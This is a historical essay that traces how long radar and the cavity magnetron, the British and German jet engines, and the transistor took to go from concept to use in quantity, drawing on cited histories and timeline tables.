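American researchers started before the British but took longer to get pulse radar working. In 1922 Albert Taylor and Leo Young, whose group soon became part of the new Naval Research Laboratory, noticed that a passing steamer disturbed a radio signal across the Potomac. They suggested using the effect to detect enemy ships, but the Navy did not pursue it. In 1930 their colleague Lawrence Hyland noticed by accident that aircraft disturbed radio signals too. By 1932 the laboratory could detect aircraft 50 miles away, but only with continuous waves, which did not show their position. Robert Page began work on pulses in 1934, with little money, and DeGering dates Page's first success to April 1936, almost a year after the British success at Orford Ness.

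The Army's Signal Corps developed two sets from this work, the SCR-268 for aiming searchlights and guns and the longer-range SCR-270 for early warning. By late 1941 the Army had six SCR-270s around Oahu, Hawaii. Spare parts were so scarce that most of the sets ran only from four to seven in the morning.

On 7 December two privates at the Opana station, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, kept their set running after seven to practice. At 7:02 they detected a large number of aircraft approaching from the north and telephoned the information center. Most of its staff had gone to breakfast. The officer on duty, Kermit Tyler, was a pilot who had been there only once before. He assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California and told the privates not to worry. They tracked the Japanese force until 7:40, shortly before it attacked Pearl Harbor.

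DeGering calls this a failure of organization more than of technology. Two officers had studied an exercise on the mainland and returned to Hawaii only three days earlier to start building a proper warning system. The Army's radar worked about as well as it needed to, but the Army did not yet have anything like Dowding's filter room.

### Why short waves mattered

British scientists were already testing radar in aircraft in 1939, on a wavelength of 1.5 metres, but an aircraft could not carry an antenna large enough to focus waves of that length into a narrow beam. The width of a beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a one-metre antenna gives a beam about 6 degrees wide. At 1.5 metres, the same antenna hardly forms a beam, and a 6-degree beam would require an antenna 15 metres across.

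The beam was so broad that some of its energy always went straight down. The echo from the ground swamped echoes from anything further away than the aircraft's height, so a night fighter flying at 3,000 metres could not detect a bomber 4,000 metres ahead. RAF crews still managed to use these sets, and No. 604 Squadron shot down its first bomber with one in November 1940. But scientists working on airborne radar had repeatedly asked for shorter waves.

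The obstacle was generating enough power at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. One cycle of the wave lasts a third of a billionth of a second, and electrons in ordinary tubes took too long to cross from one electrode to another. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) describes how tube designers of the 1930s shrank the gaps between electrodes to fractions of a millimetre and still got very little power. Mark Oliphant, who led the physics department at Birmingham University, wanted about a kilowatt.

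### An afternoon in Birmingham and a summer at Wembley

Most of Oliphant's group worked on a different device, the klystron. John Randall and Henry Boot, who had been away at a radar station or had no fixed task when the others divided up the work, got a minor job on detectors. They needed a microwave source to test the detectors, so they turned to the magnetron, a tube in which a magnet bends the paths of the electrons. Redhead (2001), in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*, reports that they settled the basic design in one afternoon's discussion in November 1939.

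Their magnetron was a copper block with a hole through the middle and six smaller cavities opening into it. A heated wire, the cathode, ran down the central hole and gave off electrons, and a magnet made them circle past the openings. Each cavity resonated at a frequency set by its size, as a bottle does when someone blows across it, and the circling electrons fed energy into the oscillation. Poor facilities and a move to a new building delayed the first run until 21 February 1940, when the magnetron produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres.

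The magnetron was still a laboratory apparatus. Sealing wax closed its joints, a pump had to run constantly to maintain the vacuum, and it sat in a large electromagnet. In April the Admiralty asked the British General Electric Company (GEC) at Wembley to make a version for field use. Eric Megaw's team there sealed the tube permanently, cooled it with air and fitted a light permanent magnet.

Megaw also ran the tube in short pulses at very high voltage. This suits radar because the strength of an echo depends on the power in the pulse, while the heating of the tube depends on its average power. He replaced the thin wire with a much thicker cathode coated in oxide. Electrons returning to the cathode knocked more electrons out of the coating and so increased the current, although engineers had expected them to destroy it. Henri Gutton had already shown this effect in Paris, and his superior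 Maurice Ponte brought one of the French tubes to Wembley in early May 1940, days before the German invasion of France.

The first GEC tube with an oxide cathode produced 5 kilowatts according to Redhead and 15 according to *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013). Both sources give 10 kilowatts for the eight-cavity version that GEC had ready in August. According to IET's *GEC Wembley Laboratories and the Cavity Magnetron*, the laboratory made the early tubes itself because there was no time to transfer the design to a factory. By the end of 1941, GEC and a second firm had made 2,000 tubes.

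### The earlier cavity magnetrons

Randall and Boot did not know that others had been there before them, in a clear case of simultaneous invention:

| Who | When | Result | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Samuel, Bell Telephone Laboratories | Patent filed 1934 | Four cavities | The magnet coil allowed only weak fields |
| Alekseev and Malairov, Leningrad | 1936–37 | 300 watts at 9 to 10 cm | The cathode burned out at higher power |
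| Japan Radio Company, with the navy | 1939 | 500 watts at 10 cm | Too little magnet material and factory capacity to make the improved 1941 version, which had a permanent magnet, in quantity |

The Soviet physicists published their work only in 1940, and the Japanese navy kept its research secret. Japan later put 10-centimetre sets on warships, but too late to rival the Allied ones. Blanchard and colleagues found German patents for cavity designs from 1935 and 1938, so Redhead's claim that nobody in Germany worked on cavity magnetrons is too strong, but no German radar used those designs.

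Better tubes would not have been enough in the Soviet Union. A group in Kharkov had some of the world's most powerful magnetrons by 1934 and built a pulsed radar with them before the war. The group worked in isolation under heavy secrecy and had to evacuate to Central Asia when the Germans advanced in 1941, according to *Development of the First Soviet Three-Coordinate L-Band Pulsed Radar in Kharkov* (Kostenko, Nosich and Tishchenko, 2001). The Kharkov radar never went into serial production, though Soviet factories made other radar sets during the war.

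### The Tizard Mission and the Radiation Laboratory

Early in 1940 Tizard suggested giving Britain's military secrets to the United States and Canada in exchange for help with production. Ministers and officials argued about it for months, and Churchill gave his final approval on 9 August. The resulting mission took one of the GEC tubes across the Atlantic, and on 19 September two of its members showed the tube to American scientists, who had nothing comparable. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, noted that the Americans could now start two years ahead of where they had been.

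Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the tube on 6 October. Samuel was one of the experts who discussed it there, six years after his own patent. Bell's engineers then X-rayed it, found eight cavities where the British drawings showed six, and briefly suspected a trick. Megaw explained by telephone that he had forgotten to update the drawings. By 2 December, Bell had delivered five copies to the new Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded to develop microwave radar.

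According to Brittain, the laboratory built magnetrons into more than 100 different radar systems, and the United States spent over $2 billion on radar during the war, about as much as the atomic bomb cost. Other parts of the sets also needed work, including the semiconductor detectors in the receivers.

The first magnetron radar flew in a British aircraft in March 1941. Night fighters had production sets by the spring of 1942, and from January 1943 bombers carried H2S, a set that showed the ground through cloud. In May 1943 Germany withdrew its submarines from the North Atlantic convoy routes. Microwave radar on ships and aircraft was one of several reasons, along with codebreaking and long-range patrol aircraft. May 1943 is therefore a reasonable date for the use of microwave radar on a scale that mattered.

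### Where the time went

Chain Home had a working device 47 years after Hertz's publication, with the Orford Ness set of June 1935, and was in decisive use after 52 years. Counting from Hülsmeyer's patent, the intervals are 31 and 36 years. Hülsmeyer's device did not use pulses, so one could instead count from Butement and Pollard's set of 1931, which gives 4 and 9 years.

The phenomenon behind the cavity magnetron dates from 1924, when a Czech and a German physicist independently reported very rapid oscillations in magnetrons. The device concept dates from Samuel's patent. The first working device was either the Leningrad tube of 1937 or the Birmingham tube of 1940, which is 13 to 16 years after the 1924 reports and about 2 to 5 years after the concept. The device came into use 19 years after the reports and about 8 years after the concept.

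| Period | What set the pace | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain Home** | | | |
| 1888 to about 1925 | Hardly anyone pursued detection, and the parts were poor | Idle | 37 years |
| About 1925 to February 1935 | The parts existed, but sponsors saw little need | Idle | 10 years |
| February 1935 to August 1937 | Trials at Orford Ness and the first stations | Experiment | 30 months |
| August 1937 to September 1939 | Building about 20 stations | Manufacturing | 25 months |
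| September 1939 to September 1940 | Waiting for the German attack | None | 12 months |
| **Cavity magnetron** | | | |
| 1924 to December 1934 | Learning how magnetrons oscillate | Theory and experiment | 10 years |
| December 1934 to November 1939 | Separate groups building cavity tubes | Experiment | 5 years |
| November 1939 to March 1941 | Prototype, sealed tube and first flights | Experiment | 16 months |
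| March 1941 to May 1943 | Making sets and getting them into service | Manufacturing and organization | 26 months |

The idle years before Chain Home fall into two periods. An inventor in 1910 would have lacked good amplifying tubes and a way to time an echo. By the mid-1920s, physicists were using radio pulses to measure the height of the ionosphere, so a determined government could probably have had a crude radar by about 1930. It would have had less reason to want one, since bombers were slower then and Germany had no air force.

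Five years and seven months passed between the 1935 proposal and September 1940, about as long as between the Frisch-Peierls memorandum and Hiroshima. The theory took Wilkins a few weeks at most. The table doesn't list organization as a cause of delay for Chain Home because Tizard and Dowding worked on it while others were building the stations. Nobody had done this in Hawaii, where organization did cause delay.

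The five years before the Birmingham design seem to be the most avoidable part of the magnetron's lead time. Samuel's 1934 design already had the cavities, Alekseev and Malairov's group in Leningrad had reached 300 watts by 1937, and makers of ordinary radio tubes were already using the oxide cathodes that the Leningrad group lacked. Someone who knew about all three, and had a customer for the result, might have built a tube like Megaw's before the war.

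## The jet engine in Britain and Germany, 1930 to 1944

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied to patent a jet engine in January 1930. He needed a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine better than any that existed, whereas the builders of the Chain Home radar network could buy most of their parts. For five years nobody would pay him to develop the components. The RAF's first jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, entered service in July 1944. German engineers started about five years after Whittle, but the Messerschmitt Me 262 was in service within three months of the Meteor.

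### Why poor parts give no thrust

A turbojet draws in air, compresses it and burns fuel in it. The hot gas expands through a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor, and then leaves through a nozzle as a fast jet, which pushes the engine forwards. The cycle can work because hot gas releases more energy when it expands than cold air takes to compress.

Losses can easily wipe out that surplus. Suppose a perfect compressor would need 100 units of work, and the hot gas can give up 200 units as it expands. If the compressor has efficiency *c* and the turbine has efficiency *t*, then

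energy left for the jet = 200 − 100 ÷ (*c* × *t*)

If the compressor and turbine are both 80 per cent efficient, 44 units of energy are left after driving the compressor. If both are 70 per cent efficient, driving the compressor would take 204 units, more than the turbine supplies, so the engine cannot keep running. The energy the gas can give up rises with its absolute temperature, so gas 25 per cent hotter would give up 250 units, leaving 46 even at 70 per cent efficiency. But the turbine blades must survive that heat while spinning almost 300 times a second.

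Most engineers of the 1920s thought this ruled out the gas turbine, but Whittle disagreed. In his 1945 lecture *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, he recalled that people assumed the poor efficiencies of existing compressors and turbines were inevitable. He also saw that an aircraft offered some advantages. Air at high altitude is cold and so takes less work to compress, and the aircraft's own speed does some of the compressing. The turbine only has to drive the compressor, so the rest of the expansion avoids the turbine's losses.

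### Five years without money

Whittle discussed jet propulsion and gas turbines in a thesis he wrote as a cadet in 1928, and thought of combining them about 18 months later. The Air Ministry turned him down because it thought the practical difficulties of a gas turbine were too great. According to Mortimer's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, Alan Griffith, a government scientist with gas turbine ideas of his own, had advised the ministry that Whittle's proposal deserved no further attention. Private firms also turned him down in 1930, during the Depression. Whittle gave up hope of building the engine, though he still did some work on it on paper, and he let his patent lapse by not paying the renewal fee.

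In May 1935 two former RAF officers offered to find backers. Whittle thought them "extremely optimistic" but agreed. A firm of investment bankers put up the first £2,000, about a sixth of what the Air Ministry had released after the Daventry experiment, and the partners founded a company, Power Jets, in January 1936. (Whittle's lecture says March.)

The ministry did give Whittle some support. It was a shareholder in Power Jets from the start, because Whittle held some of his shares in trust for it, and it let him stay at Cambridge for a postgraduate year to work on the engine. But it began funding development only in June 1939, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, which Whittle's son Ian compiled.

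### Combustion and broken turbines

Whittle wanted a single compressor wheel to raise the air pressure fourfold, although the best he knew of raised it only two and a half times. He assumed it would be 80 per cent efficient, while his critics thought he would be lucky to get 65. His team first planned to test each part separately, but decided this would take too long and cost too much. In June 1936 they ordered almost all of an engine from British Thomson-Houston, a large engineering company.

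Whittle's engine first ran on 12 April 1937 and immediately accelerated out of control because fuel had collected unseen in the combustion chamber. This happened several times, and Whittle recalled people nearby running away. By August the engine had reached 13,600 revolutions per minute, against a design speed of 17,750. The compressor performed far below its target, and some of the fuel was burning behind the turbine, where it could not help drive the compressor.

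*A Tribute to a Cambridge Engineering Student* (Cohen and Knell, 1996) uses extracts from Whittle's lecture to describe the engine's development. A turbine failure wrecked the second version of the engine on its ninth run. The third version ran from October 1938 until its turbine disc broke in February 1941. Combustion was the main problem throughout. The team spent two years on a system that vaporised the fuel before burning it, then abandoned it for one that sprayed the fuel as fine droplets.

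Shortage of money made these failures more damaging. Power Jets often reused parts from one version in the next, so it could not test several designs side by side the way Groves later did with uranium plants. A richer company would still have had to solve the combustion problem, but could probably have done so sooner.

On 15 May 1941 an experimental aircraft, the Gloster E.28/39, flew for 17 minutes on a new Whittle engine, the W1.

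### Heinkel and Junkers

Hans von Ohain, a young physicist at Göttingen, conceived his own jet engine by 1935, though historians disagree about whether he knew of Whittle's patent. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel hired him and paid for the work. Von Ohain's first engine burned hydrogen, which ignites so easily that he could put off the problem of burning liquid fuel. He remembered running it in March 1937, a month before Whittle ran his, but Mortimer points out that Heinkel gave the date as September.

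The Heinkel He 178, powered by a later version of von Ohain's engine, made the world's first turbojet flight in August 1939, almost 21 months before the British aircraft flew. But it made only two flights, of about six minutes each, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department, while the British W1 engine ran for 25 hours on the bench and 10 in the air before its first inspection. Heinkel later dropped von Ohain's design.

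The engine that Germany built in quantity, the Jumo 004, came from Junkers, where Anselm Franz took charge of turbojet work in 1939. It had an axial compressor, in which rows of small blades push the air straight back, whereas Whittle's centrifugal compressor flung air outwards from a spinning wheel. An axial compressor makes the engine narrower, which is better for fast aircraft, but its blades are much harder to design. A centrifugal compressor produces a useful rise in pressure even if its designer gets the airflow badly wrong.

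The first Jumo 004 ran in October 1940. In March 1942 Junkers flight-tested it under a piston-engined aircraft, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet*, and in July the Me 262 flew on two Jumo 004s.

### What nickel did

Hot metal slowly stretches under load, which engineers call creep. A spinning turbine blade pulls outwards against its root, so it gradually lengthens until it breaks or scrapes the casing. In Britain, the Mond Nickel company developed the Nimonic alloys, which resisted creep much better than steel. Special Metals' *NIMONIC alloy 75* describes the first as 80 per cent nickel and 20 per cent chromium, with small additions of titanium and carbon. Whittle's prototypes used this first alloy for turbine blades, and a stronger version, Nimonic 80, followed.

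Jones (2013), in *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet*, dates the first Nimonic alloy blades for the production engine to May 1942, a year after the E.28/39 flew. So Britain could fly a jet without the new alloys, but probably could not have made one reliable enough for a fighter squadron. The alloys were also developed partly because of the jet. *Creep Resisting Alloys for Aircraft Gas Turbines* (1962) reports that their production began to meet an urgent military need while Whittle was developing his engine. If he had found funding in 1930, metallurgists might have started earlier too.

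According to *Early German gas turbine development*, a post on an aviation forum, the German steelmaker Krupp knew that an alloy with 60 per cent nickel would withstand more heat than its existing alloy, Tinidur, which had 30 per cent. Krupp did not introduce the better alloy because it expected nickel to be scarce in a war.

Franz had used nickel, cobalt and molybdenum freely in the first Jumo 004. For the production version, the 004B, his team made the hot parts from mild steel with an aluminium coating, according to Military Wiki's *Junkers Jumo 004*. They made the turbine blades hollow and cooled them with air from the compressor. The blades were made first of Tinidur and later of Cromadur, which contained almost no nickel. The redesign also made the engine about 100 kilograms lighter.

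The 004B needed an overhaul after 25 hours. The Welland, the British production engine, could run for 150 hours, according to Russell's review of *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, a book by the historian Hermione Giffard. The difference mattered less in combat, where aircraft were lost quickly. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, cites a German investigation of 1942 which found that a Focke-Wulf 190 fighter on the western front lasted 25 hours on average before it was lost or beyond repair. At that rate, most of a 150-hour engine's running time would have gone unused.

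### The quarrel with Rover

Power Jets had about 25 employees at the start of 1940, too few to mass-produce engines. The government gave production of the engine to Rover, a car maker. In May 1940 Whittle found flaws in the design and began a revised version, the W2B, but Rover did not receive the W2B's aerodynamic design until early 1941. By then Rover was setting up factories in north-west England, away from the bombing, with many young and inexperienced staff.

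The engine kept surging, meaning that airflow through the compressor broke down, and it fell short of its design thrust. Whittle accused Rover of altering his engine, and Rover did secretly begin a rival version in the autumn of 1941. In Whittle's layout the hot gas doubled back on itself through ten curved combustion chambers, held together by 1,800 small nuts and bolts. Rover straightened the path, which made the engine much easier to build. Rolls-Royce, which took over the project in April 1943, later developed that version as the Derwent.

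Rover had to put an unfinished design into production, so Jones reasonably defends it against the many writers who blame it for the delay. But Rover was slow to skew the turbine blades by five degrees, the change that finally gave the engine its full thrust. It did this in March 1943, almost two years after Whittle's side first proposed it among many other changes. The delay arose because Rover and Power Jets did not trust each other, and it is not obvious that more brilliant designers at Power Jets would have shortened it.

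The Ministry of Aircraft Production also gave conventional engines priority. Budrass argues that the British project accelerated only after the Allies had encountered German jets. Rolls-Royce did not freeze the Welland's design until July 1944, the month the Meteor entered service.

### Were the German engines cheap substitutes?

By the end of the war, German factories had built about 6,500 jet engines, against 745 in Britain and 296 in the United States, where General Electric had started by copying Whittle's design. *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (Giffard, 2016) argues that Germany built so many mainly to replace piston engines, which were more expensive, so the figures may not mean that its technology was far ahead.

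Germany's new piston-engined aircraft were failing or running late. Key.Aero's *Wartime German jet engines were made on a vast scale* names the Me 210, the He 177 and the Me 309, whose troubles strained an industry that already could not meet demand. A Jumo 004 took about 700 hours of labour, against 3,000 for a piston engine, and Junkers could use prisoners and other unskilled workers to make it. Giffard argues that the air ministry knowingly gave up reliability and safety for quantity. About a third of the German jet engines never entered service, according to Russell.

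Budrass, a historian of the German aircraft industry, thinks this greatly underrates the German programme. In February 1939, before any jet had flown, the German air ministry planned to spend 25 million marks (about £2.3 million) on turbojets and rocket engines over two years. Power Jets received £1.3 million from 1939 to the end of 1943. This comparison somewhat overstates German spending relative to British, since the German figure includes rockets and the British one leaves out Rover and Rolls-Royce.

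Budrass's evidence about motives is stronger. In March 1938 Willy Messerschmitt told the ministry that he would not put a proposed 2,350-horsepower piston engine in his fighters even if he had one, because of the drag at high speed. When Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement, chose the 004B for mass production on 25 May 1943, his officials praised its reliability and power. Milch also switched two synthetic fuel plants from aviation petrol to diesel for the jets, which would have been a large sacrifice for a stopgap. Budrass attributes the high output partly to workers who became available in 1944, when Germany cut bomber production.

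Giffard (2018), in *What is technical success?*, denies that she belittled German engineering. She argues that the jet was worse than existing piston engines in some crucial respects, and that Germany adopted it because of its desperate circumstances. She also concedes that her labour figures for piston engines come from bomber engines. BMW had cut the time to build some piston engines to 1,250 hours by the end of the war, so the labour saved by building jets may have been closer to half than to three quarters.

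Mortimer objects that Giffard, in her earlier thesis, gives too much credit to government researchers and too little to Whittle. That may be fair, but it hardly affects her argument about production.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than Budrass and Giffard suggest. German engineers began work on jets because they wanted speed, as Budrass documents well. Giffard better explains why the ministry accepted an engine with a 25-hour service life and had thousands built. That choice probably shortened the lead time, because Junkers did not have to wait for better blades.

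### Two fighters that decided little

Neither the Meteor nor the Me 262 changed the course of the war. The Meteor's first task was to intercept V-1 flying bombs, and it destroyed little more than a dozen of the thousands that Germany launched. The Me 262 was much faster than any Allied fighter, but it reached regular units only in the autumn of 1944, after a trial unit had flown it in combat that summer. Junkers made just 234 engines in the second quarter of 1944 and 894 in the third. By the time aircraft were plentiful, Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots.

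The idea that the Me 262 might have done so comes partly from hindsight. In Shells and Pebbles' *Might and Right* (2024), Giffard reports finding no use of the phrase "wonder weapon" in central Nazi propaganda, and argues that Cold War beliefs about decisive technology shaped the phrase's later meaning. Even so, a few hundred Me 262s in early 1943, with fuel and experienced pilots, might have inflicted heavy losses on American daylight bombers.

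October 1951 is a better date for the jet engine's use on a scale that mattered. That month, the US Air Force stopped sending its piston-engined B-29 bombers on daylight raids because of losses to MiG-15 jet fighters over Korea.

### Where the fourteen years went

The phenomenon dates from 1903, when the Norwegian engineer Ægidius Elling ran a gas turbine that produced more power than it used. Whittle's first engine came 34 years later, and the change in Korea 48 years later. Counted from Whittle's patent application, the intervals are about 7 and 22 years. Counting from the French engineer Maxime Guillaume's 1921 turbojet patent instead would add nine years to each of these.

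The table stops at entry into service, because the later years mostly concern improved engines.

| Period | What set the pace | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | | | |
| January 1930 to January 1931 | Whittle seeking support | Organization | 12 months |
| January 1931 to May 1935 | Almost nobody working on the engine | Idle | 52 months |
| May 1935 to January 1936 | Finding investors | Organization | 8 months |
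| January 1936 to April 1937 | Designing and building the first engine | Experiment | 15 months |
| April 1937 to May 1941 | Combustion and turbine failures | Experiment | 49 months |
| May 1941 to July 1944 | Turning the W2B into a production engine | Manufacturing | 38 months |
| **Germany** | | | |
| 1935 to October 1940 | First designs to first run of the Jumo 004 | Experiment | About 5 years |
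| October 1940 to May 1943 | Redesign to save scarce metals, and flight tests | Materials and experiment | 31 months |
| May 1943 to October 1944 | Retooling and mass production | Manufacturing | 17 months |

In Britain, experiment took 37 per cent of the time, manufacturing 22 per cent and organization 11 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent was idle. Theory has no share because Whittle had done enough of it by January 1930 to justify a first engine. Materials also have no share, although the wait for Nimonic blades probably accounts for some of the manufacturing time.

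Whittle lost most of his lead over the Germans during the years when he had no funding. Lord Kings Norton, who chaired Power Jets after the government nationalized it, judged in *A Wrack Behind* that jets would have come much later without Whittle. That is plausible for Britain, but Junkers would probably have built the Jumo 004 without him.

If the Air Ministry had paid for an engine in 1930, Whittle might have had one running by about 1932, since his first engine took only 15 months once he had £2,000. The years of combustion trials would still have followed, but an experimental jet could perhaps have flown by 1936 or 1937, and the RAF might have had jet fighters early in the war if the alloys had been ready in time.

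## The transistor: from semiconductor theory to mass production

A transistor is a small piece of solid material in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger current. Radios and telephone networks need to amplify weak signals, and until the 1950s they relied on vacuum tubes, which were bulky and fragile and used a lot of power. Julius Lilienfeld described a solid amplifier in 1925 and patented the idea long before anyone could build it, as happened with the jet engine. Physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories got a different kind of solid amplifier to work in 1947, and manufacturers took about twelve more years to learn to make reliable transistors in bulk.

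### A patent without a theory

Lilienfeld, a Polish-American physicist, filed his patent in Canada in October 1925, according to the biography *Julius E. Lilienfeld*, and in the United States a year later. Physics Today (1964) reprinted the American patent, which describes a film so thin that an external electric field would change how well it conducts. The Computer History Museum's *1926* adds that he proposed copper sulfide for the film and people kept trying to build such devices through the 1930s. The idea was sound, but Ian Ross, later president of Bell Labs, and his colleague George Dacey did not make the first working transistor of this type until 1952.

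In 1925 nobody understood how semiconductors conduct. The British physicist Alan Wilson explained it in 1931 with quantum mechanics. Electrons in a crystal can have energies only within certain bands, and a completely full band carries no net current. In a semiconductor, the gap between an almost full band and the almost empty one above it is small enough for heat to lift a few electrons across. Each leaves behind a hole. When a neighbouring electron fills the hole, it leaves a new one where it was, so the hole moves and behaves like a positive charge.

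Engineers can add electrons or holes by "doping" the crystal with impurities. Germanium and silicon atoms have four outer electrons, all held in bonds. An arsenic atom has five, so it adds a spare electron and makes the crystal n-type (negative). A gallium atom has three, so it leaves a hole and makes the crystal p-type (positive). In his Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, Bardeen (1956) noted that one impurity atom in ten million greatly changes how well germanium conducts. Accidental impurities have the same effect as deliberate ones, so engineers had to make a semiconductor extraordinarily pure before they could control it.

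Experimenters in the 1930s mostly used copper oxide and selenium, which were commercially useful but hard to control. When their measurements disagreed with the theory, they could not tell whether the theory or the sample was at fault. Nelson (1962) points out in *The Link Between Science and Invention* that Wilson's work implied that every semiconductor contains both electrons and holes, but that almost everyone ignored whichever was scarcer, the minority carriers. The type of transistor Bell Labs invented depends on these minority carriers.

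### Why the field effect failed

Radar receivers needed crystal detectors, so wartime funding paid for the purification of germanium and silicon. A group at Purdue University worked on germanium from March 1942, according to Bray (1997), who joined the group as a graduate student, while Bell Labs worked on silicon. By 1946 both materials were fairly pure, and metallurgists could dope them with measured amounts of impurities.

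In April 1945 William Shockley of Bell Labs proposed an amplifier much like Lilienfeld's. He would place a metal plate close to a thin film of semiconductor without touching it. A positive voltage on the plate should draw extra electrons into the film, which would then conduct better. Almost no current would flow to the plate, so a weak signal there could control a strong current through the film. Shockley calculated that the effect would be large enough to amplify. His colleagues tested it that May and June and detected no effect, although in some tests the predicted effect was over a thousand times the smallest they could measure.

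By March 1946 John Bardeen, a theorist who had joined the group that autumn, proposed that the extra electrons were getting stuck in "surface states" at the face of the crystal, where they carried no current and shielded the interior from the plate. He later attributed a factor of 50 to 100 of the discrepancy to the poor quality of the films and the rest to the surface.

The group spent the next year and a half studying surfaces. In *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*, Riordan and Hoddeson (1997) use the laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what followed. On 17 November 1947 the experimenter Walter Brattain found that a conducting liquid on the crystal could overcome the surface states. Four days later he and Bardeen had an amplifier, but it worked only at very low frequencies. On 8 December they replaced its silicon with the kind of germanium Purdue had developed, and the power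 gain rose to 330.

To get rid of the slow liquid, Brattain deposited gold on the germanium, expecting a layer of oxide to insulate it. The oxide layer failed, and the gold touched the crystal. A positive voltage on the gold then increased the current through a nearby metal point, the opposite of what he and Bardeen had expected. Bardeen realized that holes were flowing from the gold into the germanium and on to the point. He estimated that two contacts about 0.005 centimetres apart would amplify power. Brattain wrapped gold foil around a plastic wedge, slit the foil along the edge and pressed the wedge onto the crystal. This point-contact transistor worked on 16 December.

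Nelson counts about thirteen people who played a major part, within a solid-state department that cost roughly half a million dollars a year. Early in 1947 Bray, at Purdue, noticed that germanium conducted unexpectedly well near a metal point, but he did not realize that injected holes were the cause. Riordan and Hoddeson think Purdue might well have invented the transistor first had its physicists understood this. Two German physicists in France independently made a similar device in 1948. Bardeen thought the transistor might have come sooner if anyone had recognized the role of minority carriers. But good germanium became available only during the war, so an earlier insight would probably have saved two or three years at most.

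### Growing better crystals

The point-contact transistor was a poor product. Nelson reports that its performance could change if someone slammed a door. In January 1948 Shockley worked out a sturdier design, the junction transistor, with no delicate points. A very thin p-type layer, the base, separates two n-type regions, the emitter and the collector. A voltage barrier holds the emitter's electrons back from the base. A small positive voltage on the base lowers the barrier, and at room temperature

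current is multiplied by *e*^(*V* ÷ 0.025)

where *V* is the added voltage. An extra tenth of a volt therefore increases the current about 55 times. Most of the electrons cross the base before they can fall into a hole, and the collector pulls them out on the far side.

Ordinary germanium is made of many small crystals, and too few electrons lasted long enough in it to make the crossing. The chemist Gordon Teal knew that minority carriers, such as these electrons, lasted 20 to 100 times longer in a single crystal, but Shockley ignored his advice to use single crystals. The National Academies' *Gordon K. Teal* describes how Teal and a colleague, John Little, had to work after hours and roll their equipment into a closet each night. Late in 1949 Jack Morton, who was in charge of turning the transistor into a product, gave Teal modest support.

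Teal's machine dipped a seed crystal into molten germanium and slowly drew it out, so that the melt froze onto the seed as a single crystal. In April 1950 he and Morgan Sparks grew a complete junction transistor by adding a p-type impurity and then an n-type impurity during the pull. Bell Labs announced the junction transistor in July 1951.

Another Bell employee, William Pfann, solved the purity problem in 1950 and 1951 with zone refining. A heating coil melts a narrow band of a germanium bar, and the molten band moves from one end to the other. Most impurities dissolve better in the liquid than in the solid, so the band carries them along, and workers cut off the dirty end. If the solid takes up only a tenth as much of an impurity as the liquid, the front of the bar freezes with about a tenth of its original amount, and more passes remove more. The Computer History Museum's *1951* reports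 a best result of one part impurity in ten billion. The germanium in the first transistors had contained about one part in a hundred million.

### Selling the recipe

Bell Labs began offering transistor licences in late 1951, at $25,000 each. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, had two motives. He wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions, because the US government was suing Bell's parent company, AT&T, under antitrust law. He also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor faster than Bell could alone.

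In September 1951 Bell held a symposium with the armed services for nearly 300 guests, but an engineer who attended recalled in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell kept its manufacturing secrets for licensees. Licensees learned the manufacturing methods in April 1952, over nine days that included a tour of the factory at Allentown, Pennsylvania. Published counts of the companies present range from 20 to 40. EEJournal uses the figures in Bell's own history, which lists 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. The printed proceedings became known as "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

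Texas Instruments, then a small maker of oil-prospecting and military equipment, bought its licence in early 1952 and was selling transistors by the end of the year. The Soviet Union had no such course. The CIA's *Production of Semiconductor Devices in the USSR* judged that Soviet factories were two to four years behind American ones, despite intensive Soviet study of the basic physics. That fits the view that the scarce knowledge was about manufacturing, though Soviet industry had other handicaps.

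### Prices and output

In May 1952 American firms were making about 8,500 transistors a month, according to Radio-Electronics' *Transistor Production at All-Time High Level* (1952). The armed services took 6,000 of them. Fewer than 100 were junction transistors. A company that needed 2,000 for a product would have had to buy most of the country's remaining monthly output.

| Year | American output or sales | Price |
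|---|---|---|
| 1952 | About 8,500 a month in May | $18 by mail order |
| 1953 | Probably under 1 million | Over $8 in hearing aids |
| 1954 | 1.3 million | $3.89 on average |
| 1955 | 3.6 million | $3.36 on average |
| 1966 | 850 million | |

The figures for 1953 to 1955 come from Dukat (1956), in *The Transistor in Industry*. The averages are sales revenue divided by units. *Invention & Technology* gives the 1966 figure.

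Hearing aid makers adopted transistors first because customers would pay extra for a small device that used few batteries. By 1954, 97 per cent of hearing aids used only transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. That October the Regency TR-1, a pocket radio with four germanium transistors from Texas Instruments, went on sale for $49.95. It sold more than 100,000 units.

### Silicon and the planar process

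Germanium transistors stop working above about 75°C, which made them unsuitable for much military equipment. Silicon tolerates far more heat but melts at 1,415°C, and molten silicon reacts with almost any container and picks up impurities from it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* describes how Morris Tanenbaum at Bell Labs made a silicon transistor in January 1954, and a team under Teal, who had moved to Texas Instruments, made one in April. Both groups used high-purity silicon from DuPont, for which Texas Instruments paid $500 a pound. Two successes within three months suggest that a lack of sufficiently pure silicon had been delaying the silicon transistor.

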